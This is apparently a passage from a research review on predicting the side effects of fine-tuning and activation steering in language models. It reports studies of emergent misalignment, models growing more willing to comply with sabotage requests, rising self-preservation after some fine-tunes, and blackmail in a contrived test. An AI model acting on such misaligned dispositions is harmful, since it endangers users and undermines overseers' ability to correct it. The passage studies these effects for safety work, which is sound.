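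Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it suggests that similar fine-tunes can use some of the same components.

These datasets all consist of advice, which may be why the results are so similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared misalignment directions across datasets in different formats. For some datasets, they rewrote the same content as code, for example by turning bad medical advice into functions that return the wrong medical decision.

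| Model | Training datasets | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

An intervention confirmed that the difference matters. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.28%. A developer who extracts a misalignment direction from an advice dataset therefore cannot assume that removing it will reduce misalignment in a model trained on code.

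The result seems to conflict with the large overlap between code and other subjects in Nadaf's persona subspaces. But Nadaf extracted those subspaces by describing different writers to the original model, whereas Li and colleagues used models that were already fine-tuned. The original model may have a general representation of a reckless writer even if different fine-tunes produce misalignment partly in other ways.

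Drake and Eberstadt reached the intermediate conclusion that misalignment is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset mostly uses its own direction. They corrected for the fact that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. The correction reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The strongest remaining overlap was 0.27, between code and medicine.

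*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that there is only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, retraining misaligned models on good examples seemed to make them resistant to becoming misaligned again, but the resistance disappeared once the good and bad answers had similar lengths. This result is a useful warning about superficial differences between datasets, but it is weaker evidence against a causal representation because, as Nadaf points out, the study did not intervene on the model's activations.

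### How closeness to the training data affects the spread

Li and colleagues offer a different forecast based on activations, one that does not use a direction for misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each test prompt's activation and the average activation for the training prompts. The smaller this distance, the more evil the answer tended to be after training, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

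The figure probably overstates how well the method would predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. For the advice datasets, the closest prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully, but open-endedness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

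Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is unlike giving a model an evil persona, because models they simply told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. But the correlations varied widely, from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. A persona could also be easier to activate with prompts that resemble the training data. Still, the results count against a simple version of the inference account in which training shifts the writer's character equally for every question.

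Distance to the training prompts is also similar to the activation factor in the single-layer gradient formula. The projection difference leaves out this factor, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the omission often matters.

### Why training might favour the broad solution

Even if a model could learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, broad misalignment might be easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues argued this in a 2026 paper. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the paper presents broad misalignment as the more stable solution, with the lower loss. Making a model generally malicious requires shifting one representation that affects many answers, while making it malicious only about medicine also requires it to learn when not to be malicious.

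*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule. It found no strong runs in which the model fitted the training data at least as well but remained more aligned elsewhere. This fits the argument that broad solutions are easier to find, but does not rule out narrow ones.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether shifting a model's activations along a misalignment direction helps it learn insecure code. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they measured the slope of the training loss as they moved the activations in that direction. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. The shift therefore made both kinds of code more probable, so much of the drop in loss on insecure code may come from something other than misalignment.

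Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter cannot easily learn insecure code as a separate skill, so it uses the existing direction as a shortcut. Misalignment fell from 10.4% with rank-1 adapters to 1.3% with rank-64 adapters. However, higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank alone may not explain the difference. Extra capacity did not prevent misalignment from bad medical advice, which produced about 22% misaligned answers even when they trained every weight. They suggest that learning bad medical advice already brings the model close to broad misalignment, leaving less room for a separate narrow solution.

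The same loss slope, ignoring its sign, also ranked four datasets correctly by how much misalignment they produced: insecure code (slope 0.004, misalignment rate 0.1%), sports (0.106, 6.4%), finance (0.130, 13.9%) and medicine (0.150, 21.7%). But Drake and Eberstadt measured these slopes after training, so they did not forecast the misalignment. A random ranking of four datasets would also be correct one time in 24.

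### Blocking broad misalignment while keeping the narrow skill

Concept ablation fine-tuning provides better evidence than Nadaf's removal experiment that a narrow solution exists. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers identify unwanted concepts in a model's activations, remove them throughout training, and then use the trained model normally.

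For the insecure-code data, kh4dien and colleagues took candidate directions either from the main directions in which ordinary fine-tuning had changed the activations or from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They looked at the text that activated each candidate most and chose the candidates related to misalignment, such as those for crime, violence or secrecy.

Removing the directions found by the first method reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than models trained with the method when their code was equally insecure, so the method did more than slow down learning. Removing random directions, or the largest ones without checking their meaning, reduced misalignment less.

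Drake and Eberstadt found a similar result with a single misalignment direction. Removing it while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code nearly as often, in 8.0% of its coherent code compared with 10.4% for the random control. These experiments therefore address the main weakness of Nadaf's study, at least for insecure code. Models can learn the narrow skill with much less broad misalignment if training cannot use certain existing directions.

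Most of these methods choose the directions using a model that has already been fine-tuned, so they are better suited to testing causes than to forecasting.

Pushing activations away from misalignment can have the opposite effect from removing the direction. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the direction while training every weight on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting random directions did not raise it. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the subtraction by moving the weights further towards misalignment. The direction clearly influences what the model learns, but this is not enough to predict the result of every intervention on it.

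### Overlapping features

The superposition account offers another explanation for both the shared directions and the spread of misalignment. A language model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of many features must partly overlap. If training strengthens one feature, it also strengthens others that point in a similar direction.

Suppose the feature for insecure code is (1, 0), the feature for harmful advice is (0.8, 0.6) and the feature for cooking is (0, 1). Training that moves the activations by (1, 0) raises their projection onto harmful advice by 0.8 and leaves their projection onto cooking unchanged. In this example, misalignment can spread even if the model has no representation of a malicious writer.

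According to Drake and Eberstadt, Gouki Minegishi and colleagues found in a 2026 study that the closeness of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. Nadaf explains the researchers' suggestion that features lie close together because they often occurred together in the original training text. But he notes that the study's derivation is an intuition, and that the researchers did not measure the gradients that supposedly spread from one feature to another.

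If the accumulation account is right, broad misalignment is a by-product of training, but activations can still forecast it. Choosing between the inference and accumulation accounts therefore does not settle which measurement to use. Experiments that remove directions do not settle which account is right, because removing a group of overlapping harmful features could have the same effect as removing a representation of a malicious writer.

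### Why a cause need not be the best predictor

Gradients can forecast a side effect even when an existing representation carries all of it. Let c be the model's average position along a persona direction, and suppose that its rate of misaligned behaviour, f, depends on the weights only through c. If L is the loss on the training data, a small step changes f by about

−η f′(c) (∇c · ∇L)

where f′(c) is how quickly misalignment rises as the model moves along the direction. If f′(c) is 2, ∇c · ∇L is −3 and the learning rate η is 0.01, the forecast rise is 0.06. The gradient comparison includes the effect of the persona even if the researcher has never identified the direction.

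A measurement can also predict misalignment without identifying its cause. For example, Li and colleagues measured the distance between prompts, but this distance does not show which representation makes the answers harmful. Conversely, Vetter and colleagues showed that data can activate a harmful persona feature without making the model misaligned.

Nadaf used activations to test what causes misalignment and gradients to forecast it. He did not test whether a dataset's position along the persona subspace predicts how misaligned the model will become. His causal results are a reason to try this forecast, but they do not show that it would be more accurate than one based on gradients.

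An accurate forecast needs more than the right representation, because the training method also affects how much misalignment appears. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% when they trained every weight. Both runs used the same starting model and data, so the projection difference would give them the same forecast. Gradients could in principle distinguish the runs, because the trainable weights differ, but Drake and Eberstadt did not compare forecasts of this kind.

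## Whether either measure can forecast a full profile of side effects

A developer about to fine-tune a model wants to know about many behaviours at once, including ones with no obvious connection to the data. Most of the successes described so far concern one trait, such as evil, or one dataset. A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that comparing activations or gradients usefully forecasts the whole profile of side effects. The sceptic might grant that similarity has some predictive value, but argue that a developer would do better to measure the side effects of other fine-tunes and assume that the next one will have much the same effects.

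### Measuring 24 traits against one another

The best evidence for the sceptical position comes from Hunter and colleagues, who raised 24 traits one at a time and measured how all the others changed. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has had no training as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised each trait in up to four ways: a system prompt telling the model to show the trait, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward.

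A separate language model judged every response. It first decided whether the response gave any evidence about the trait, then scored the trait from 0 to 100. Before averaging, Hunter and colleagues stretch the ends of the scale by converting each score s:

stretched score = log[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]

A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to the stretched score, and a rise from 90 to 100 adds 3.15. They average the stretched scores over the test questions for a trait and divide by the standard deviation of single-question scores. A side effect of 1 is therefore a change of one standard deviation.

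The researchers tried to keep the traits separate by scoring every reference answer for every trait and rewriting questions that brought out several traits at once. They also excluded 24 of 240 runs because the training or prompting had barely changed the targeted trait. In the remaining runs, the average side effect was typically about a quarter as large as the intended effect.

Some of the side effects would have surprised most developers. On average across the three models, fine-tuning on examples of cooperation raised compliance with requests to harm or sabotage someone by 0.84, raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered agreeableness by 0.52. Self-preservation rose by 1.10 after training a model to claim that it is sentient, and by 0.57 after training it to reason from moral rules. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so any single figure could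 be partly due to chance, but these increases in compliance, punitiveness and self-preservation appeared in all three models.

### What predicted the side effects

Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of forecasting the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. Each correlation in the table is calculated from the pooled data for all the models that had that forecast.

| Forecast | ρ |
|---|---|
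| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data that targets no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in human personality | 0.32 |
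| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

None of these forecasts was made by measuring activation similarity or gradient similarity. The closest are those Claude made when instructed to assume that side effects follow the alignment between trait directions in activation space. But Claude could read only the tests' descriptions and questions, so it had to guess how the directions aligned. The comparison therefore provides a baseline for similarity measures but doesn't show whether one could beat it.

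Other results suggest that the measures have a strong baseline to beat. In the experiment on nine rules described earlier, the side effects of training a different model correlated about twice as strongly with the actual side effects as activation similarity did. The gap would be similar here if activation similarity did about as well as Claude. The much higher correlation of 0.741 in the study of OLMo's values comes from an easier task, ranking many values for a single dataset. Someone who knows which values usually change can do well at that task without knowing anything about the dataset.

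The forecasts also differ in what they require. Training other models on the same data gives the best result, but the developer has to do the fine-tuning that the forecast was meant to precede, though perhaps on a cheaper model. Telling the model to show the trait requires no training, which makes it the fairest comparison for a similarity score. However, someone has to describe what a model would learn from the data, which is easy for 50 examples of cooperation and much harder for a mixed set of customer conversations. Activation and gradient similarity can be computed directly from the examples.

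Putting examples in the prompt avoids this difficulty, but it worked well only for the base model, where the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.16 for the version trained as an assistant. Other forecasts that use a few examples in the prompt as a stand-in for training, such as the autoencoder method that predicted changes in exam scores, may also work poorly for models trained as assistants.

Forecasts by a language model, Claude, were only moderately accurate. Their correlations with the actual side effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.35 depending on the theory Claude was told to use, and no theory improved on giving it none. One set of instructions was to assume that traits go together in models as they do in people. This worked fairly well for traits such as narcissism and power-seeking, but not for self-preservation, which has no close human equivalent. For cooperation training, the forecasts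 were negatively correlated with the actual side effects (−0.44).

Before releasing their results, Hunter and colleagues held a public contest to forecast a subset of the experiments. People could submit either a table of numbers or a written theory that Claude would turn into numbers. Some experiments trained a model to show more of a trait, and others trained it to show less. The best outside entry, called Quine, scored 0.36 on a measure where chance is about 0 and the highest possible score is 0.85 (megasilverfist, 2026, *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*).

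Quine leads with 0.36 only if the scoring ignores the 672 table cells that the entry left blank. Ignoring blanks lets a forecaster skip the hard cases. The organisers had intended to count blanks as forecasts of no change, and under that rule Quine scored 0.28 and came fifth of 16. The theory based on human personality then came first with 0.30, and the lowest entries scored 0.19. The differences near the top were within measurement error. Every entry beat chance, but none came close to what Hunter and colleagues had achieved by fine-tuning other models.

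### Drift as a baseline

The average effect of training on other traits predicts side effects surprisingly well for a method that doesn't use the dataset. To predict how training on trait A will change trait B, Hunter and colleagues take the mean change in B across the runs that targeted other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average run made the model more inclined to claim sentience (+0.72), more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.56) and less caring towards the user (−0.99).

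The drift in this model points back towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant, and at 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the training that turned the model into an assistant. This would help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data so often weakens refusals.

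It also makes the result for cooperation less strange. Training Qwen3.5-9B on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, so much of the 0.84 may have little to do with cooperation. Cooperation training also lowered caring about the user by 0.52 across the three models, which is less than the average fall in Qwen3.5-9B. A developer who saw only the cooperation run could easily invent a psychological explanation for a change that most other runs also produced.

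Hunter and colleagues trained each model on three datasets built in the same way but without a target trait, to check how much change comes from fine-tuning itself. The resulting shifts went partly in the same direction as the drift (ρ = 0.46), but they were smaller and forecast the side effects less well than the drift did (0.34 compared with 0.58). So some of the drift probably comes from what the trait datasets have in common. The drift also depends on which 24 traits are averaged, and a list with more antisocial traits might produce a different one.

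A more basic limitation of drift is that it gives every dataset the same forecast. A developer can use it as a reason to test refusals after any fine-tune, but not to tell which of two datasets is safer. A similarity score that predicted the differences between datasets could be useful even if its overall correlation were lower than drift's. Conversely, a score could correlate fairly well with the measured effects just by being high for the traits that usually rise. The informative test would be to subtract the drift from the measured effects and see whether similarity predicts the remainder.

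There are signs of drift in activations too. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and measured how each run shifted the model's average activation on 50 neutral prompts. The cosine similarity was positive for all 276 pairs of shifts, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even for pairs of traits that tend to move in opposite directions in the behavioural tests. A shared direction made up about half the length of each shift.

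A shared shift can hide the fact that two traits are opposites. Suppose drift moves the activations by (2, 0), one trait adds (0, 1) and the opposite trait adds (0, −1). The total shifts are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.6. Subtracting the drift leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

When Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the real data, however, traits that should have been opposites were no more opposed than random pairs. The subtraction doesn't create an artefact here as it did in Giordani's comparison of two code datasets, because with 24 shifts of similar length it pushes the average cosine only slightly below zero, to about −0.04. The average shift can't be a return to a base model, because the starting model already was one. It may come from learning to answer in the style of an assistant.

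This result counts against the idea that the geometry of activations matches the pattern of side effects, but it is weaker evidence against the projection difference. The shifts were measured after training, so they are not forecasts, and neutral prompts may give a trait little opportunity to appear. Chen and colleagues' persona vectors instead come from responses that openly show the trait. Hunter and colleagues did not test whether either kind of direction could predict the measured side effects.

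### Whether a symmetric score can forecast asymmetric effects

A single cosine or dot product between traits A and B gives the same forecast whether the model is trained on A or B. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the effect of A on B correlated only weakly (0.18) with the effect of B on A. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training on spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training on power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12.

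This is a real handicap for similarity scores, but it is easy to exaggerate. The best symmetric forecast for a pair of traits is the average of the two effects. If the effects in the two directions vary equally and have a correlation of r, this forecast has a correlation with the actual effects of

√((1 + r) / 2)

With r = 0.18, the result is 0.77. This is only a rough guide, because Hunter and colleagues report a rank correlation and slightly adjusted their forecast from reversed effects. Still, it is higher than the correlation for any forecast in their comparison. Asymmetry alone therefore does not prevent a similarity score from being useful, although it rules out a nearly perfect one.

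A gradient forecast also doesn't have to be symmetric. The data that trains a trait and the responses that test for it are usually different, so each trait has two gradients. The forecast for A's effect on B compares A's training gradient with B's test gradient, and the reverse forecast compares B's training gradient with A's test gradient. Suppose the gradients are as follows:

| | Training gradient | Test gradient |
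|---|---|---|
| Trait A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Trait B | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |

Training on A raises both A (dot product 2) and B (dot product 1). Training on B raises B (dot product 1) but lowers A (dot product −1). The forecast becomes symmetric only if the researcher also uses the training examples to measure A and B.

The optimiser can also break the symmetry, because Adam's first step depends mostly on the signs of the gradient's components, not their sizes. Suppose the gradient for A is (5, 1) and the gradient for B is (1, −2). Their dot product is 3, so with plain gradient descent, training on either makes the other more likely. With Adam, the step for A is proportional to (1, 1), whose dot product with B's gradient is −1, so training on A makes B less likely. The step for B is proportional to (1, −1), whose dot product with A's gradient is 4, so training on B still makes A more likely.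 A forecast based on Adam's actual step, like Nadaf's, can reflect this difference.

The scale used to measure the traits can also cause asymmetry. If a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, no training can make it refuse much more, so an effect in that direction will look close to zero even if the reverse effect is large. Hunter and colleagues allowed for this by excluding pairs where the reversed effect was near zero and its trait started near the floor or ceiling. The correlation was still only 0.18, so floor and ceiling limits are unlikely to be the main explanation for the asymmetry.

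Reversed effects predicted side effects much better in reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56. One possible reason is the cancellation that Zhu and colleagues derived, which removes whatever the model's answers share. The remainder depends mainly on how answers that show more of the trait differ from answers that show less, which is close to what the test measures. The training and test gradients may therefore be more alike than in supervised fine-tuning, and a symmetric forecast requires them to be alike.

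The projection difference also avoids the symmetry objection, which applies to the simpler method of comparing two trait directions by their cosine, as in the experiment on nine rules.

### What steering shows about activation similarity

A forecast from activations can be wrong about where training will move the model, or about how that movement will change its behaviour. Steering lets researchers study the second problem separately, because they choose the movement themselves. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using three models and 67 behaviours, ranging from conciseness to the detection of harmful intent. The researchers steered each behaviour at five strengths, had a language model score the responses for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4, and fitted a line to see how each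 score changed with steering strength. This took about 128,000 responses per model.

Side effects were statistically significant in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. When the effects in both directions were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough.

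Cosine similarity between the steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the measures. But most of the failure must have another cause, because even when the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric score gets one of them right. Such a score could in principle predict the sign of 87% to 91% of the effects across the pairs studied.

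The likelier cause is that the direction that produces a behaviour is a poor guide to how the behaviour will show up later in the model. Ong and colleagues therefore use a separate direction to recognise each behaviour. For each behaviour j, they train a probe r_j on ordinary responses to predict the judge's score from the activations a few layers after the point of steering. They also fit a matrix W that predicts how activations change between the two layers. The forecast for steering along v_i is

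forecast effect on j = (W v_i) · r_j

This forecast can be asymmetric. Suppose the steering directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W leaves them unchanged. If the probe for A is (1, −0.5) and the probe for B is (0.5, 1), steering towards A raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. A forecast based on the cosine between the steering directions, which is 0, would miss both effects.

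The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the forecast and measured side effects of a steered behaviour, with that behaviour's results withheld from the forecaster.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the written descriptions | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Cosine of the steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probes without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
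| Probes with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Average effect of other steering on each behaviour | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Results for the most similar steering direction | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Repeated measurement | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The probes with W forecast side effects clearly better than cosine similarity does, and they require no steering experiments. Among the 10% of effects that the method forecast to be largest, it gave the right sign for 68% to 78%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But its forecasts are still far less accurate than a repeated measurement. When Ong and colleagues replaced the predicted change in activations with the actual change under steering, the forecasts improved little, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes. A probe that recognises a behaviour in ordinary text apparently does not capture everything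 that makes a model produce it.

The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour being measured. Some behaviours change easily whatever the researcher steers, and ranking behaviours by their average response identified the largest side effects better than the probes did. The average predicted the sign of a side effect much less well. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the average effect of other training predicts both the size and the sign fairly well. This may be because many fine-tunes of the same model seem to drift in the same direction, while steering can push a model towards either longer or shorter answers, and that pattern dominates the steering results.

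The best forecast in the table comes from finding the steering direction with the highest cosine to the new one and copying its previously measured side effects. This suggests that similarity could help a developer choose which earlier experiment to consult, even when it predicts side effects poorly by itself. A company that regularly fine-tunes models could keep its side-effect measurements and look up those for the most similar dataset, although Ong and colleagues tested the idea only for steering.

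In a popular safety check, developers compare a steering direction with the direction for refusal and treat a low cosine as a sign that steering will not affect refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusals. The result does not transfer directly to fine-tuning, which can change the weights in every layer, but there is little reason to trust the same check in this harder case.

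### The writer of the training data

Developers often fine-tune a model on responses written by another model, called the teacher. The teacher's habits can carry over to the fine-tuned model even when the data has no target trait. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues had three models write neutral datasets and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each one. They then compared the change in each of Llama's traits with the difference in that trait between the teacher and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B as the teacher, 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for a Nemotron model.

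These correlations overstate the teacher's influence somewhat. Both quantities subtract the original Llama's score, so they tend to rise and fall together even if the teacher has no effect. For example, if training pulled every trait towards 50 regardless of who wrote the data, a trait on which Llama had scored 10 would rise, and most teachers would also score above 10. This may be why Hunter and colleagues found that 0.38 was no better than chance. The other two figures are high enough to suggest a real influence.

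The cosine between two trait directions cannot reflect this influence because the calculation doesn't use the training data. The projection difference and the gradients do use the responses, and a teacher that flatters users will probably leave some flattery in its answers to neutral questions. Activations can even reveal preferences that readers miss, as they did with the hidden preference for pandas in the training data. But the developer has to measure the relevant trait, and a neutral dataset doesn't indicate which of the teacher's traits to check.

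Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses matters in commercial models too. According to Google DeepMind, most of the safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, June 2026) reports that finding and deleting the examples that cause a bad property often works surprisingly poorly.

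One study examined three traits of a Gemini model that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. It traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher (the model that wrote the fine-tuning responses) by comparing Gemini's training with OLMo's. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different teacher's removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts did not. The teacher mattered less for negative emotion.

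Filtering can fail because the remaining examples come from the same teacher, and almost any of them may teach the trait, as suggested earlier for ordinary data. Suppose any 100 of a teacher's 1,000 examples are enough for the model to learn a trait. Each example then pushes the model towards the trait, so a score that rates all 1,000 as harmful is correct, but the model still learns the trait after 900 are deleted. Replacing examples, unlike deleting them, also shows the model a different way to respond.

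Engels and Nanda consider seven possible explanations for failed filtering. One is that some examples show the trait too mildly for the filter to detect. Another is that a model trained on a second model's outputs can pick up that model's traits even from unrelated data, if both started from the same weights. They still do not know which examples or features of the data pass on the traits after filtering. An example's effect can also depend on what else is in the dataset, so adding up separate scores for each example may not give the effect of training on them together. The projection difference and the first-order gradient forecast both average separate scores for each example, so neither can represent these interactions.
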